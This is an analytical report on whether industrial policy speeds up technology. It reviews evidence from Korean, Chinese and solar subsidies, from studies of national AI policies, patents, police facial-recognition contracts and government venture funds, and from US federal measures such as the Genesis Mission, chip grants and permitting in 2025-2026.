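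Lane found that investment in untargeted industries kept rising, even though cheap credit for targeted firms could have left others short of funds. One likely reason is that Korean firms could also borrow abroad, including from Japan. A government that subsidises AI cannot count on avoiding shortages in the same way, because the world's supply of the most advanced chips is harder to expand than a country's supply of credit.

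Economists disagree about the benefits of Korea's drive. Kim, Lee and Shin, whom the IMF chapter cites, argue that it directed resources to the wrong firms. The chapter contrasts Korea with Brazil, whose large industrial programmes in the same decade were less successful. Korea supported several private firms in each sector and withdrew help from those that missed their export targets, while Brazil relied on state-owned companies that sold mostly at home.

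The Korean programme was designed to help the country catch up. Planners studied Japan's earlier plans and chose sectors that were technologically within reach. Foreign lenders doubted that Korea could manage even these, and in 1969 the World Bank refused to back a steel mill because Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". Lane's results suggest that the lenders underestimated what a country in Korea's position could learn. They do not show that Korea improved on the world's best steel sooner than another country would have.

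### Chinese subsidies and Made in China 2025

The evidence on China is thin compared with the amount of debate about it. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes the systematic study of Chinese industrial policy as still in its infancy. The spending is large, at between 1.7% and 5% of GDP according to *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre.

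In *Picking winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2023) examined direct subsidies to companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. Less productive firms tended to get more money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Subsidies that officials labelled as support for research or new equipment did no better. Employment rose slightly, at least for a time. In a summary on VoxChina, the economists suggest that officials may care more about jobs and stability than about efficiency. A government that rescues failing firms would produce the same pattern, so the study is better evidence that China did not pick winners than that subsidies made firms less productive.

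The Chinese government launched Made in China 2025 in May 2015 to move the country from cheap goods to advanced ones in ten fields, including information technology, robotics, aircraft and electric vehicles. It never published a list of the firms it supported, so Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, searched the annual reports of listed companies for the programme's name. They compared 718 manufacturers that mentioned it with 939 that did not, using data from 2011 to 2018.

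After a firm first mentioned the programme, its innovation subsidies rose by about 20% relative to other firms. Its research spending rose by about 0.45% of sales, a substantial increase given that the average firm spent 3.9%. But Branstetter and Li found no clear improvement in patents, productivity or profit margins. The patent comparison is hard to interpret because the chosen firms' Chinese patents were already growing faster before 2015 and officials used patents to choose firms. The productivity estimate is imprecise, consistent with anything from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 5%, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

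The chosen firms received more subsidies for innovation, but not more subsidies in total. The study therefore mainly tests a change in the purpose of support rather than an increase in its amount. The other firms also received plenty of state money.

That helps to explain why reviews of the whole economy are more positive. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, found that Chinese companies still trailed foreign rivals in most of the ten fields but were closing the gap, and had reached parity or taken the lead in several. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also concludes that the strategy drove upgrading in many of them. These reviews describe what happened in the targeted industries, while Branstetter and Li ask whether the listed firms linked to the programme improved more than similar firms. Chinese electric car makers, for example, could have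 advanced quickly for reasons that had little to do with the programme, such as a huge home market or older subsidies. Rhodium Group also found that China cut its imports largely through diffusion, by pressing foreign firms to make their products in China.

*Picking Winners in China* does find that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but lowered the recipients' economic performance. Chinese policymakers might accept that tradeoff if a few of the firms later became important innovators, but the study found no sign of this.

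### Ships and semiconductors

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019), in *China's Industrial Policy*, studied shipbuilding, which China chose as a strategic industry in the mid-2000s. Much of the support could not be observed directly, so they used data on shipyards around the world to infer how much it had lowered Chinese yards' costs, then simulated the industry without it. They estimated that the policy raised Chinese investment in shipyards by about 140% and China's share of the world market by about 40%. Chinese yards took most of the extra sales from yards in other countries, mainly Japan and South Korea.

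The policy increased China's market share, but at a high cost. Subsidies for new entrants were the most wasteful, because they attracted small, inefficient yards that stood idle when demand fell. The same money would have achieved more if it had gone to more productive firms and if more of it had been spent during downturns. Shipbuilding is a mature industry, and China's larger share of it did not mean that the world's best ships improved sooner.

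Semiconductors matter more directly to AI. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) studied learning by doing, in which manufacturers' costs fall as they gain experience. Many governments justify chip subsidies by saying that domestic production helps domestic firms learn. The paper found that such learning exists but is smaller than commonly believed, and that much of it crosses borders.

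Part of the reason is that chip designers working with several factories carry know-how between them. Licences and foreign investment spread it too. A subsidy to one country's factories can therefore lower costs in another. But firms or governments can withhold the most advanced technology from a particular country, which stops the spillover from reaching it. These estimates are preliminary and come from a model, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

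### Solar power, where catch-up reached the frontier

Solar panels are the best evidence that subsidies can help a country that starts behind reach the frontier. Engineers at Bell Labs in the United States made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and Japanese, German and American companies led the industry in the early 2000s. China had hardly any solar industry when Suntech, its first large panel maker, started in Wuxi in 2001 with local government backing. Suntech's founder had trained in Australia, where researchers had developed some of the best cells. Chinese firms became the largest producers within about a decade and now make most of the world's panels.

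Chinese cities competing to attract solar firms introduced subsidies at different times. *Ray of Hope?*, by Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, used these differences to estimate the subsidies' effects. It compared each subsidising city with a weighted mix of cities without subsidies, choosing the weights so that the mix had followed the same path before the subsidy began. If a city's solar output had moved like 60% of one neighbour's and 40% of another's before the subsidy, the later output of that mix shows roughly what would have happened without it.

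Subsidies for production and innovation led to lasting increases in local solar firms' output and patenting. Subsidies for installing panels did little for local industry, presumably because residents could buy panels made elsewhere. The patenting gains are stronger evidence of invention than the Made in China 2025 study found. The results may overstate the national effect, because some of a city's gain could have come from firms that would otherwise have opened in another city.

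Lower costs probably came largely from experience. The IMF's annex models a young industry in which costs fall by 19% each time a country doubles its total past production. A follower whose costs are 1.0, against 0.7 for the leader, must roughly triple its past production to reach 0.7, and by then the leader's costs will have fallen further. With enough subsidy and export sales the follower may catch up, and in the model it can overtake if it starts close enough. Chinese solar firms had both subsidies and export sales. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, so German electricity users paid for many of the panels that gave Chinese firms this experience.

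Chinese firms have since taken the lead, and others are trying to catch up. The IMF simulated a 30% production subsidy for renewable energy equipment in the European Union and found that European costs would still not fall to China's 2024 level before 2035. Chinese firms also reached the technical frontier. In November 2022 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi set a world efficiency record for silicon cells by converting 26.81% of sunlight into electricity, slightly more than the previous record by Japan's Kaneka. Chinese firms caught up in volume roughly ten years after Suntech's founding and in cell efficiency just over twenty years after it. The subsidies very likely brought cheap solar power to the whole world sooner, although nobody has measured how many years sooner.

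This approach was wasteful because local governments financed more factories than the market needed. Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013, but China still had dozens of other producers. A national government that had backed only its first champion would have failed.

The leading solar technology also changed unusually slowly. Most panels still use silicon, as the first cells did, so experience gained in 2005 was still useful in 2015. Frontier AI models, however, go out of date within months. Chips, servers and the running of existing models are more like solar panels, because producers can learn to cut costs by doing the same thing many times. This is a reason to expect more from subsidies for AI hardware than from those for a national model, including in China, where state funds now support both.

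### Output rises more reliably than invention

Production or market share grew in Korean heavy industry, Chinese shipbuilding and Chinese solar power. Gains in productivity and invention were less consistent. Korean labour productivity and Chinese solar patents rose, but the studies of Chinese listed firms found no clear gains in productivity, and the worldwide study found no average gain in domestic patents.

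A subsidy pays a firm to build and sell more, which it can do with technology it buys or copies. Inventing something new also requires ideas and skilled people, which take longer to acquire.

Exports are the most plausible explanation for the better cases. Korean manufacturers and Chinese solar firms could not rely on subsidies alone, because they had to satisfy foreign customers who could buy from someone else. But exports cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese shipyards also exported heavily without doing as well. For AI, this is a reason to be wary of judging a programme by how many users or contracts a national champion wins at home, since a government can raise those numbers by telling its own agencies what to buy.

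### Whether four years is too short

Supporters of industrial policy reply that these studies stop too early. Baquié and colleagues accept that innovation can take a decade or more, so their result rules out only a quick average effect. In Korea, the export advantage emerged only gradually, and Lane warns that short evaluations may miss the full effect. Choi and Levchenko, whose work the IMF chapter cites, found that subsidised Korean firms were still growing faster than others up to 30 years after the subsidies ended. TSMC needed about 30 years to take the lead in chipmaking.

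The reply is strong for industries like steel and solar power, but it does not hold for every programme. Branstetter and Li extended their data to 2021, six years after Made in China 2025 began, and still found no gains in patents or productivity. Waiting longer also makes it harder to tell what caused a success, because thirty years after a subsidy, a firm's growth partly reflects its managers, its customers and a good deal of luck.

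AI developers release better models every few months, so the industry would be very different by the time an effect that takes a decade to appear arrived. Factories and trained engineers might still be valuable then, as Korea's were.

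## Studies of AI policies and their measured effects

Governments began adopting national AI policies in the early 2010s, and a few economists have measured what followed. They have studied national strategies, Chinese police contracts for facial recognition, and Chinese state investment funds. They have counted patents, software products and investment deals, but none has measured the capability of the world's best models.

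### National AI policies and inventors' patents

*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, uses difference-in-differences to study AI inventors in 42 countries. It compares the change in inventors' productivity after their country's first national AI policy with the change among inventors in countries that did not yet have one. The data include about 1.57 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019. American inventors count as covered from 2011, when their government launched a robotics research programme, and British inventors from 2015, when the Alan Turing Institute was founded. Measuring each inventor against their own record controls for lasting differences in talent or national culture.

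To see whether inventors took more risks, Liu and colleagues scored each AI patent's novelty from its text. Google publishes a list of 64 numbers for every patent, computed so that patents on similar subjects have similar numbers. The researchers used these numbers to count the highly similar patents filed in the same year, and classed a patent as novel if there were none. For example, if 40 inventors apply to patent ways of spotting pedestrians in video and one applies to patent an unusual way for a robot to fold laundry, only the robot patent is novel. By this measure, 26% of the average inventor's AI patents in a year were novel.

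After a policy, that share rose by 2.8 percentage points, but inventors filed fewer patents in total and received far fewer citations. The table also shows two checks on these estimates. One uses another statistical method, designed for policies that start in different years. The other applies the main method to non-AI patents, which an AI policy should hardly affect.

| Change after a national AI policy | AI patents, main method | AI patents, second method | Patents outside AI |
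|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patents that are novel | +2.8 points | +1.0 point | not tested |
| Number of novel patents | +3.4% | +1.2% | not tested |
| Number of patents | −9% | 0% | −9% |
| Citations received | −38% | −16% | −33% |
| Citations per patent | −30% | −17% | −36% |

The falls are relative, since inventors in both groups filed more patents over time, but filings grew more slowly among those with a policy. If a country's inventors would otherwise have gone from 1,000 patents a year to 1,500, a 9% fall means they reached about 1,365.

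Liu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a J-curve, in which output drops before it rises. In their account, researchers who leave safe projects for exploratory ones run into dead ends at first, and their few good ideas pay off later. Novel patents were about 12% more likely than the average patent to be in the top tenth by citations, and about twice as likely to be in the top 0.1%. The gap between the two groups of inventors also began to close about three years after a policy. By the eighth year, inventors with a policy had more patents in the top 1% than expected from the comparison, though still fewer patents overall.

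Little data supports the eighth-year result. The data end in 2019, so only a country whose policy began by 2011 can have an eighth year, and of the 25 countries whose start dates Liu and colleagues list, only the United States qualifies. American AI research had other reasons to thrive in those years, such as the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, which had little to do with a robotics programme.

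The estimates for patents outside AI raise a more serious doubt. Liu and colleagues describe these effects as much smaller than those for AI patents, but the two sets of estimates are about the same size. The non-AI estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero effect, so this check is inconclusive. Still, the similarity suggests that something besides AI policy may have slowed inventors in these countries. The second method, moreover, finds no fall in the number of AI patents. Both methods find a rise in novelty, so that finding is more believable than the fall in patents.

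Even the rise in unusual patents has two possible explanations. A patent may be unlike any other because its inventor saw an opportunity first, or because everyone else had considered the idea and dropped it. If policy money drew people into unpromising work, they would also file more unusual patents and receive fewer citations. Liu and colleagues argue that subsidised researchers did not stop trying, since lazy inventors would file routine patents, but this does not rule out inventors working hard on bad ideas. Only later breakthroughs could distinguish the two explanations, and the evidence on those comes mostly from the United States.

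Patents also miss much of modern AI, whose advances appear mainly in models and papers. Machine learning accounts for only about 3% of the American AI patents in the study, compared with 33% for planning and control and 23% for hardware. Liu and colleagues cite research papers to explain ChatGPT's origins. A national policy could have helped someone build a better language model and barely shown up in their data.

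The novel share rose in 11 of the 25 countries and fell in 14. In China it hardly changed, while inventors filed about 13% more patents, which looks more like catch-up than exploration. Some of the policies have little to do with research. Liu and colleagues use 2016 as Canada's start date, the year they give for a directive on automated decision-making, although the country's AI research strategy came a year later. When they separated policies by type, grants and infrastructure were associated with more novelty, and guidance and regulation with less. Most of the regulation came from Europe, so this comparison may reflect other differences between Europe and the rest of the world.

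### Patents that declare government money

Unlike national averages, American patents show which inventors received public money, because the law requires them to disclose a government interest. Liu and colleagues examined about 364,000 American AI patents from 2011 to 2019. Those with government funding were 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel. They were less likely to go uncited and slightly more likely to reach the top tenth by citations, but only about half as likely to reach the top 1%.

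American grants paid for unusual work, as officials said they would, and much of it turned out moderately useful. That fits the J-curve badly, because the eventual gain is supposed to come from a few outstanding successes. Liu and colleagues reply that if funded projects regularly produced breakthroughs, private investors would probably have paid for them anyway. This is partly persuasive, but taken to its logical conclusion, it would make breakthroughs a sign of crowding out and their absence a sign of good targeting, so no result could count against the programme.

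The comparison also cannot show what the grants caused, because American grants go largely to public researchers, who might have chosen unusual problems without them. The shortage of top patents is the more relevant result for frontier AI, because developers save time mainly by using the best available idea.

### Police cameras and facial recognition

A government can also supply data that companies cannot buy. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese firms that sell facial recognition software to the police. A firm receives video from street cameras, and sometimes labelled pictures of citizens, and uses them to train an algorithm. It can then adapt the algorithm for other customers, such as shops that track people between aisles. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million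 facial images.

Beraja and colleagues compared firms that had all won a first police contract, because comparing winners with other firms would not separate the effect of the data from that of the money, reputation and connections a contract also brings. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. With more cameras per person, the system records the same face many times and from different angles, as training requires. In their data, 387 firms started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

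The economists counted the software products that each firm registered with the government and sorted them by type of customer. Three years after a data-scarce contract, a firm had released about 5.8 more commercial products than its earlier record and the industry's trend would predict. After a data-rich contract, the figure was about 7.7. The difference of 1.9 products, about 20% of what firms had released before their first contract, is the estimated effect of the extra data. Firms with more data also released 2.9 more government products, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work.

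Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, which could explain part of the gap. But the two groups had released products at similar rates before their contracts. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing, Shanghai, and contracts from a firm's home province, and when they adjusted for the size of the contract and the wealth of the area. This result is the most convincing evidence that an AI policy changed what AI firms produced.

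This evidence is still about the number of products, and a firm can release several versions of a method that its competitors already have. Beraja and colleagues did find more software for recognising faces in video, which is harder than matching still pictures, but they did not test whether any firm's algorithm became more accurate than the world's best.

### Whether states hold comparable data for general models

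State data helped in this case because the police had far more footage of faces than any company could collect, and because an algorithm trained on it also worked for private customers. General-purpose models, by contrast, learn mostly from text, computer code and images, much of which developers can gather themselves from the public internet. A ministry's records would add little to that collection, though they might be useful to a specialist.

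Beraja and colleagues name health and geography as fields where states do hold valuable data. Britain's National Health Service signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services, and they suggest that access to its records could improve Amazon's commercial products. Sharing such records might speed up medical AI. National archives and broadcasts could also improve models in a language that has little text online, which would help a national champion catch up at home. Classified research might help too, but a government would hesitate to put it into a product that anyone can use.

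Beraja and colleagues also warn that giving data to chosen firms could reduce competition by discouraging new firms from entering the market, which would slow the sector as a whole.

### What the police bought the software for

Policy in the same Chinese industry can help firms while harming citizens. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police bought more facial recognition software after protests. Because a growing city might have both more protests and more police spending, the economists used weather as an instrumental variable. Weather affects whether people protest, but it should not otherwise affect what police buy.

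Weather that usually brings people out led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the software. Those police forces also hired fewer new staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Two years after winning a first contract from an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. They were also three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not measurably lose.

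Judged by software and exports alone, this industrial policy would count as successful, but it also suppressed protest and reduced privacy, and nobody has quantified those harms. The policy did not clearly advance the technology either. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the new products are mostly what historians call "micro-inventions", small improvements that need not shift the frontier. The exports are better evidence that the firms had caught up with foreign competitors than that they had advanced the frontier.

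### The state as venture capitalist

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, and in China the central and local governments run many such funds. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of intermediate funds. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms.

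Government funds chose firms that had released, on average, about a third as much software by the time of investment as the firms private funds chose. But the government-backed firms then increased their software output by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed firms. Of the 4,115 firms that received both kinds of money, about 71% received government money first. Private funds were especially likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares directly in a firm that had released little software. Beraja and colleagues think private investors learn from the government's choice, perhaps about which firms will suit future policy.

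These patterns do not prove that state money made the firms grow, partly because a small starting point inflates growth rates. A firm that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 30 grows by only 400% but adds more than twice as many products. Privately backed firms did end the period with more software in total. Officials may also have picked firms that were about to grow, or whose products the government already planned to buy. The study has no group of narrowly rejected applicants, such as Howell had for American energy grants, to show what would have happened without the money.

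The order of investment is also weak evidence. Government funds may tend to invest earlier in a firm's life, in which case private money would come second even if investors ignored the government's choice. The 71% also covers only firms that eventually received both kinds of funding. Of the 9,623 AI firms with government money, 5,508 had no private venture funding. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the gains in innovation justify the spending.

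*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) is a newer study that gives stronger causal evidence, though it covers all industries. It uses a 2014 change to China's budget law that made it harder for cities to give subsidies. Cities that had relied most on subsidies had the strongest reason to buy shares in companies instead. A city with 10% higher subsidies before the reform later made about 3.7% more government venture investments and attracted about 3.4% more private ones, relative to other cities. Fewer new firms opened in the heavily affected cities, but those that did had more capital, and patents there received more citations.

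This is evidence of crowding in, but the reform cut subsidies and encouraged share purchases at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. Private investors might have come in partly because the government had stopped subsidising rivals of the companies they backed. The study also counts every deal equally, whatever its size.

Cheng and colleagues found that government funds prefer older firms with more capital. This can be consistent with the finding that the funds choose weaker firms, since an established company that has just moved into AI may have plenty of capital and almost no AI software. Backing such companies probably helps to spread AI through the economy.

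The size of the investments also suggests diffusion. If divided equally, the $184 billion comes to about $19 million per AI firm. Anthropic spends that much on compute in roughly four hours, at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2026. Government funds were relatively more common in China's poorer provinces, where private funds were scarce. Investment spread this widely can start firms that would not otherwise exist, but it cannot pay for a frontier training run. The data end in 2023, so they exclude the stakes state funds took in Chinese model developers in 2026.

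### Public computing power

There is less research on public computing power, although many governments now offer it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for many uses, and surveyed 229 of the papers' first authors. Papers that used more compute received more citations. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (2025) covers over five million publications in 27 scientific fields and reports that papers combining AI with supercomputers were up to three times as likely as conventional work to introduce new concepts, and five times as likely to be among the most cited.

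Neither result shows what would happen if a government gave researchers more machines. Strong research groups get more computing time because they are strong, and they would probably be cited more even without it. The second study is also mainly about scientists who use AI in their own fields, so even a causal effect would be better evidence about the spread of AI than about improvements in it.

The American pilot of a national AI research resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data, has supported over 800 projects since 2024, according to the NSF, the US government's science funding agency. That figure is evidence of demand, but not of how many projects would have found computing power elsewhere or what they discovered. The programme is also small. Bruch (2026) reported an award of $35 million over five years to run its operations centre, and Lawfare, a legal and security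 publication, argued that nearly all such American programmes are too small even for the needs of large universities.

The closest thing to a test is in Liu and colleagues' results for Japan. The first Japanese policy in their data is a 2012 project that links supercomputers for researchers to share. The share of Japanese inventors' AI patents that were novel then rose by 6.5 percentage points, the largest statistically significant increase in any country, while their total number of patents fell by about 18%. Sharing supercomputers may have let researchers try more unusual ideas. But this is one country, and Japan's share of the world's AI patents had been shrinking for years.

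Economists could run a better test where a programme grants computing time in order of applicants' scores, by applying the regression discontinuity design that Howell used for energy firms. They would need to follow the rejected applicants too and check whether those researchers rented the same chips from a cloud company.

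## The United States: what federal programmes add to private spending

In most countries, a subsidy can at best help firms that are behind the frontier, but in the United States public money could reach the firms that lead AI development. It would have to be very large to matter, because those firms and their suppliers already spend far more on AI than the government does.

### Public and private sums in 2026

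Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 to $740 billion on capital investment in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' guidance to investors: $220 billion for Amazon, $195 to $205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion for Meta. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Meta has raised the lower end of its forecast from the $130 billion it gave with its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

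Only part of this money advances frontier AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and much of the new computing power will run existing models for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on this list, but the total covers much of their compute because they rent it from companies that are.

Federal AI spending is harder to add up because it has no single budget line. For the 2024 financial year, civilian agencies requested about $1.9 billion for AI research and the Pentagon about $1.8 billion for unclassified work, according to Stanford's AI Index. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The largest new programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal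 commitments to it (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

Together these come to about $9.5 billion. That probably overstates a single year's spending, since the contract figures are ceilings and Genesis will take time to spend its money. The total is 1.3% of what the four companies plan to invest. If the government spent all of it on frontier compute and displaced no private money, the earlier formula gives a gain of about five days. If only half of the companies' spending counts as AI spending, the gain is about ten days. Giving the whole sum to Anthropic would put that company just under two months ahead of its current schedule.

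Almost none of the money buys compute for frontier developers, however. The main federal measures work on other things:

| Federal measure | Public money | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI research (2024 requests) | $3.7 billion a year | Ideas and trained people |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion committed | Use of AI in science |
| Pentagon contracts with four developers | Up to $0.8 billion | Military use of AI |
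| CHIPS Act factory grants | $39 billion over several years | Where firms make chips |
| Intel stake | $8.9 billion, all awarded earlier | Where firms make chips |
| AI exports programme | Help with federal financing | Sales abroad |
| Federal land and permits | Very little | How soon data centres open |

A general tax break may be worth as much as the direct spending. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. On a $100 server, a company saves $21 of tax at once instead of over about six years. At 8% interest, getting the money early is worth about $2.60. If the four companies buy $400 billion of American equipment in 2026, the break is worth about $10 billion to them. It favours firms that buy a lot of equipment, but it is open to every industry, so it is not industrial policy in the sense used here.

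### Stargate is a private project

On 21 January 2025, Trump announced Stargate at the White House alongside the heads of OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate is a company, not a federal programme, and it intends to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement named the initial investors as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations.

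The US government put no money into Stargate, though Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity. The only state capital among the founding investors came from the Gulf. Construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began in 2024, before the announcement, so the announcement cannot have prompted it. It may have helped with later sites or reassured lenders, but nobody has measured this.

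### Genesis puts AI into laboratories

The Energy Department (2026) counts 297 Genesis projects in the first year. In October it made 12 larger second-stage awards worth $159 million in total, about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital copy of an experimental fusion device, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. A team led by Fermilab will use AI to design chips that survive in space and other extreme conditions. Fermilab's project is the closest of these to AI hardware, but data centres do not need chips built for extreme conditions.

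This is diffusion, because the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*) and could do so with models that private companies have already built. In August the Energy Department also invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative. An open model would advance the frontier only if it beat the leading companies' models or contained an idea they had missed.

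Genesis has attracted some private support. The Energy Department's regularly updated web page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), lists more than $800 million in commitments from partners. Microsoft pledged $60 million, of which $40 million is cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years. Burt calls the pledge a drop in the bucket, and it equals about three hours of Microsoft's planned capital spending. The credits are a way to win customers, so Microsoft might have offered some of them without Genesis.

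Critics' more serious complaint is that the Energy Department's science office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Zhang describes reports of this, which Darío Gil, the mission's director, disputes. If the reports are right, part of the $5 billion is existing research money. Suppose $3 billion of it would have gone to other physics and chemistry projects. Genesis would then add only $2 billion to research spending, and the rest would change what scientists study. This would mainly hurt science outside AI and would have little effect on frontier AI for years.

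### Selling American AI abroad

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The order, as quoted by CyberScoop, aims for American AI technologies, standards and governance models to be "adopted worldwide". Groups of companies filed 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Each proposal had to combine hardware, data, models, security and applications.

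On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 groups. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a menu (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The sellers get faster reviews of export licences and priority when federal agencies consider financing.

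That month the Wall Street Journal also reported that the administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", among them Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, the purpose is to help these firms win business overseas against Chinese rivals. This is milder than the usual treatment of a champion, since such a long list does little to favour one developer over another at home. The International Trade Administration's rules for the exports programme apply the term "National Champion Enterprises" to foreign firms, which American exporters can include in their packages.

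The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country whose technology has the most users will win the AI race. It cites Nvidia, whose lead rests partly on CUDA, the software that researchers prefer for programming its chips. A larger market could also help pay for the next model. But this works only if developers are short of customers. If they are short of compute, using chips to serve foreign governments leaves fewer for training.

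Chip exports raise the same problem. The Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal in November to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. As long as packaging and memory limit production, some of those chips would otherwise go to other buyers. The deal could still help American developers if they rent the chips in Qatar, where they may find power sooner than at home. The effect on the frontier therefore depends on who uses the data centres, which cannot be inferred from the size of the sale.

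### Chip factories and government shares

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build and expand chip factories in the United States, and added a tax credit. Its main purpose is to reduce the country's dependence on Taiwan. A factory in Arizona that makes the same chips as one in Taiwan protects American developers against a blockade of Taiwan, but it does not give them better chips in ordinary times. It adds to world supply only if its owner would not otherwise have built the same capacity elsewhere. The new American factories also mostly make advanced logic dies, and AI companies are held back less by the supply of these than by the supply of packaging and memory.

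In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the largest American chip manufacturer. Intel said the $8.9 billion price came entirely from federal awards it had already won. The deal therefore gave Intel no more money than it was due, though it may have made payment more certain, and it reduced existing shareholders' share of the company. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) counts 30 such federal investments in private firms, worth $26.7 billion, across several industries.

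OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake appears to have remained a proposal. In June, Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that Trump had confirmed talks with AI developers. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations podcast still described the stake as a proposal. November's reports about national champions concern help with exports and do not mention ownership.

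Even if OpenAI goes ahead, giving the government shares would put no money into the company's research. Rebecca Patterson, one of the podcast's hosts, thinks OpenAI has plenty of access to capital, in which case the stake would change very little. Her co-host Sebastian Mallaby points out that the company is losing money. If investors lost confidence, a government that already owned shares would be under pressure to rescue OpenAI, and that could be the first time federal money paid directly for frontier models.

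That situation has become more likely. Meta spent $34.91 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and its free cash flow turned negative, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta (2026) reported that operating income had fallen 37% from a year earlier. Meta can afford this for a while, but a weaker company in the same position would depend on lenders.

### Land, permits and power

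The federal government has more influence over how quickly data centres open. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites for private AI data centres, including land at Oak Ridge and the Idaho National Laboratory.

Money alone does not remove these delays. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data centre capacity, according to Fitzgerald.

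A rough calculation shows how much removing delays for power and permits could speed up frontier AI. Suppose the world's AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year and a tenth of each year's new capacity has to wait an extra year for power or permits. Total compute is then about 7% lower than it would be without the wait, and removing the wait would bring the frontier forward by about three weeks. If half of the new capacity were waiting, the gain would be more than four months. These gains would require the chips to be ready, and the calculation covers the whole world, whereas federal officials can only speed up American projects.

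Federal officials also control only part of the process. Local governments issue most building permits, utilities decide when to connect a customer, and buyers must wait for gas turbines and transformers. A developer with a federal permit can still wait years for a transmission line. The four-month figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on what federal action could achieve, and a good permitting policy might deliver something closer to three weeks.

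### Federal measures that slow developers

Other federal policies work in the opposite direction. In June 2025 Trump raised tariffs on steel and aluminium to 50%, and he later added copper products, which data centres use in large quantities. His broadest tariffs exempted servers and chips. If buildings and electrical equipment make up a third of a data centre's cost and tariffs raise their price by 10%, the whole data centre would cost about 3% more, and a developer with a fixed budget would get less compute. That would delay progress by about two weeks, slightly more than the time gained from the equipment tax break.

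Limits on immigration affect the supply of skilled researchers, who are already scarce. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. A leading developer that pays a researcher millions of dollars can easily pay the fee, but a university or a startup may not be able to, so the burden falls mainly on the places that train future researchers.

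The administration also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, but uncertainty alone can persuade young scientists to leave academic research or the country. Any effect on frontier AI would take years to appear.

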